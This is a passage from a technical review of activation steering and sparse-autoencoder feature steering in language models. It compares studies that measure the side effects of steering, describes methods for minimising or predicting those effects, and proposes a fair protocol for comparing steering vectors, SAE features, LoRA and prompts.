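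Even within the safe range, the features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9 per cent. A feature for multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent. These numbers are noisy because Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question. In a small trial, prompts had comparable side effects.

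*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found larger side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering with a feature made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning benchmarks. The steered model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five ways of building and applying a direction, three of which add it to the hidden states and two of which remove it. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The edits targeted refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and the researchers measured their effects on 18 datasets. For a dataset with a score of y before the edit and y′ after it, they define

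effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) ÷ (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

An edit that raises its target score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores change by +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, about 0.07. A plain average would be zero because the two nonzero changes cancel out.

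The edits achieved less than 20 per cent of the possible reduction in bias. For hallucination, two methods improved Llama's accuracy on obscure facts by roughly 50 per cent, but none had much effect on Gemma or Qwen. Side effects were greatest on social behaviours, such as flattering users, and on moral and political judgements. Entanglement, the measure of these side effects, was above 10 per cent for those behaviours in Llama and about 5 per cent in the other models, but below 2 per cent for reasoning. In the most extreme cases, edits meant to reduce hallucination moved one model's political answers 28 points to the left and another's 25 points to the right. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the edit has a different purpose.

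Siu and colleagues also tested two safeguards. The default rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Removing it made edits against hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. The alternative, conditional steering, applies the edit only when the prompt's hidden states are similar enough to a reference vector. This was usually the most effective setting for hallucination and added few side effects. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the edit was applied when it shouldn't have been.

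An edit that does very little can still have a high ratio of effectiveness to entanglement on the benchmark if its entanglement is low enough. For example, an edit with an effectiveness of 0.02 and an entanglement of 0.0025 would score 8. One method scored above 7 for bias in two models although it barely reduced bias.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete map of side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, and found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They then measured how steering each behaviour changed all the others, using about 128,000 generated answers per model.

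Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect changed a rating by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random directions changed ratings by about 0.007. So the side effects come from the particular vectors rather than just from the size of the edit. About 64 per cent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which a model becomes more elaborate or more terse. Answer length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the measured side effects.

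### Collateral damage as an optimisation problem

Ordinary steering adds αv to a hidden state and accepts whatever else changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the side effects as a cost to minimise. Let h be the original hidden state and d the steering direction, both scaled to length 1. Their method, COAST, looks for the new state x that minimises

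(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

subject to two constraints:

‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

The constraints keep the length of the hidden state unchanged and fix its similarity to the steering direction at α. Many states satisfy both, and the matrix Σ determines which changes are heavily penalized.

For any other concept, with direction f, the edit changes the reading by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all other concepts gives the expression above, with Σ equal to the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over hidden states from ordinary text. The expression is then large when the edit moves the hidden state along a direction in which hidden states usually have large values.

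Suppose d is (1, 0, 0), h is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.6. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which changes the other two components as well. The state (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) meets the same constraints but leaves the second component alone. If Σ gives that component a weight of 100 and the other two a weight of 1, the weighted squared change is 1.83 for the rotation and 0.43 for the alternative. If all the weights are equal, the rotation gives the smallest change. COAST starts from the rotation and improves on it by gradient descent.

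The researchers tested the method on refusal in four chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the same rate of steering success, accuracy on six small benchmarks was up to 20 per cent higher than with plain vector addition. Most of this gain probably comes from keeping the length fixed, because simple rotation does almost as well. The table gives percentages averaged over many steering strengths.

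| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so these differences in accuracy could easily be chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as their measure of damage rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But they produced these data points by varying the strength of the edits, and stronger edits both move the hidden state further and do more harm, so the plain distance between x and h might predict accuracy just as well. COAST slows the model by only 0.9 to 4 per cent.

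### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate edit on every behaviour would take too long, so it would help to rule out bad candidates first. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this for SAE features using only measurements of the unsteered model. The inputs fall into four groups:

- the geometry of the feature's encoder and decoder directions, including how crowded the decoder direction is by similar ones
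- how often and how strongly the feature is active
- which other features are active at the same time
- how much the decoder direction would change the next-token scores if it acted on them directly

To get the true values, Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the next-token scores from one text to another. Collateral spread is how many features at a later layer change by more than a small threshold. Duan then trained a simple linear model to predict both and tested it on features left out of its training. One baseline used only how often a feature is active, and the other used only how strongly it is active.

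The table's middle columns give the rank correlation between measured values and values predicted without activation strength as an input. The last two columns give the improvement in correlation over each baseline, averaged across eight measures of side effects.

| Model | Stability | Collateral spread | Gain over frequency | Gain over strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
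| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

These correlations are useful but far from perfect, and the count of changed features partly reflects the size of the edit. Duan therefore ran a second test, which ranked new features by predicted cleanliness, selected groups with similar predicted effect sizes, and divided the count by the size of the effect. In Llama, the features predicted to be cleanest disturbed 0.21 others per unit of effect and those predicted to be least clean disturbed 0.28, but the two groups were about equally stable. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be cleanest disturbed fewer others and were more stable, while in Pythia they were only more stable. In Gemma, they disturbed slightly fewer others per unit of effect but were no more stable.

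The best single predictor also differed between models, so developers would have to refit the method for each model and SAE. Duan added each direction to a single token at a strength of 1. Predictions for such small edits may not hold at the strength of −200 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used to change Gemma's style.

Crowding, meaning how many close neighbours a feature has, is the best predictor in GPT-2 and also matters in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). Crowded features respond to small strengths, but steering them may also affect their neighbours, so a feature that looks easy to steer may be a risky choice. Isolated features need large strengths.

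For ordinary steering vectors, people have often used cosine similarity to guess whether steering one behaviour will affect another. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explains at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement they tried explains 23 per cent. One reason is that the similarity between two vectors is the same whichever behaviour is steered, but the side effects can differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

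Their own method estimates, from unsteered text, how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. It then uses linear probes for each behaviour to predict whether the change will raise or lower that behaviour. It correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 per cent of the major side effects it flagged, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The size of a side effect is easier to predict because it depends mostly on which behaviour is affected.

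A developer can also stop generating an answer early if it is likely to fail. Fan and colleagues compared steered and unsteered hidden states over the first six tokens or fewer, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the full answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Its F1 score on new concepts, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. Using its predictions, they found nearly the best steering strength while generating far less text than a full search requires.

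### Problems with the tests

Most free-text results depend on a language model's ratings. Fan and colleagues had three people check 600 of their labels and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so two raters who agree 90 per cent of the time, when chance would produce 50 per cent, have a kappa of 0.8. Ong and colleagues had a second model re-rate a sample of answers, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first model's. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models may prefer the same kind of writing. This risk is greater when the judging model also wrote the training examples, as in AxBench.

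The type of test can also affect which behaviour looks fragile. In *SteeringSafety*, reasoning changed least and social behaviours changed most. The reasoning questions are multiple-choice, so a model's wording can change a lot without changing its score, while GPT-4o rated whole answers for social behaviour. This difference can't fully explain the result, since political views also changed a great deal and that test only requires the model to agree with an opinion. But a stable multiple-choice score doesn't prove that the model's ordinary writing is unharmed.

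Choosing the steering strength that scores best on the test inflates the reported result. Suppose 14 strengths all have a true score of 0.50, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.585 on average. Choosing the strength on separate inputs avoids this, but the range of strengths tried still has to suit the method. Fan and colleagues found that vectors from linear probes needed about 20 times the strength that difference-in-means vectors needed on two of their three models. Given suitable ranges, probes did slightly better than difference in means on Gemma 2 2B, whereas in AxBench they were the worst method.

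Many studies also lack the controls needed to interpret a side effect. Siu and colleagues compare steering methods with one another and with the unedited model, but not with a prompt that has the same aim, so it is unclear whether prompting would have done less harm. Comparing with random vectors is just as important, because the preference and utility curves suggest that a large enough push in any direction degrades the text.

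### A fair comparison of four methods

Suppose a company wants a chat model to give customers shorter answers without leaving out any necessary steps. It could compare a steering vector, an SAE feature, a LoRA and a prompt like this:

1. Collect 1,000 customer questions. Use 300 to build the edits, 300 to tune them and 400 for the final test. Set aside another 400 requests in a different format, such as long emails.
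2. Write a short and a long answer to each of the first 300 questions, and use the same pairs for every method. Train the vector and the LoRA with the same objective, choose SAE features that separate short answers from long ones, and have someone write prompts after reading the pairs. Test a difference in means as well, to see what training the vector adds.
3. Try 15 settings per method. For the vector, that could be three layers at five strengths. For the SAE, it could be three features at five strengths, for the LoRA 15 combinations of rank and learning rate, and for the prompt 15 wordings.
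4. Define success in advance, for example as an answer that is at least 30 per cent shorter than the unedited model's and still contains every necessary step. On the tuning questions, choose the setting with the most successes among those that cost no more than one point of accuracy on a general benchmark. Then keep it fixed.
5. Run the final test once. Include the unedited model, a random vector as long as the chosen one, a random SAE feature at the same strength and an irrelevant prompt of the same length.
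6. Count the words automatically. Have two judges from different model families check for missing steps without knowing which method produced each answer, and have people check 200 answers.
7. Report the success rate for each format, the share of answers that became longer, and changes in other behaviours chosen beforehand, such as factual accuracy and apparent expertise. Report the costs of building and running each method too.

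If the vector succeeds on 70 per cent of the 400 questions and the prompt on 62 per cent, the difference is 8 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 if the two sets of results are independent. This difference is probably real. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be about 6.7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.
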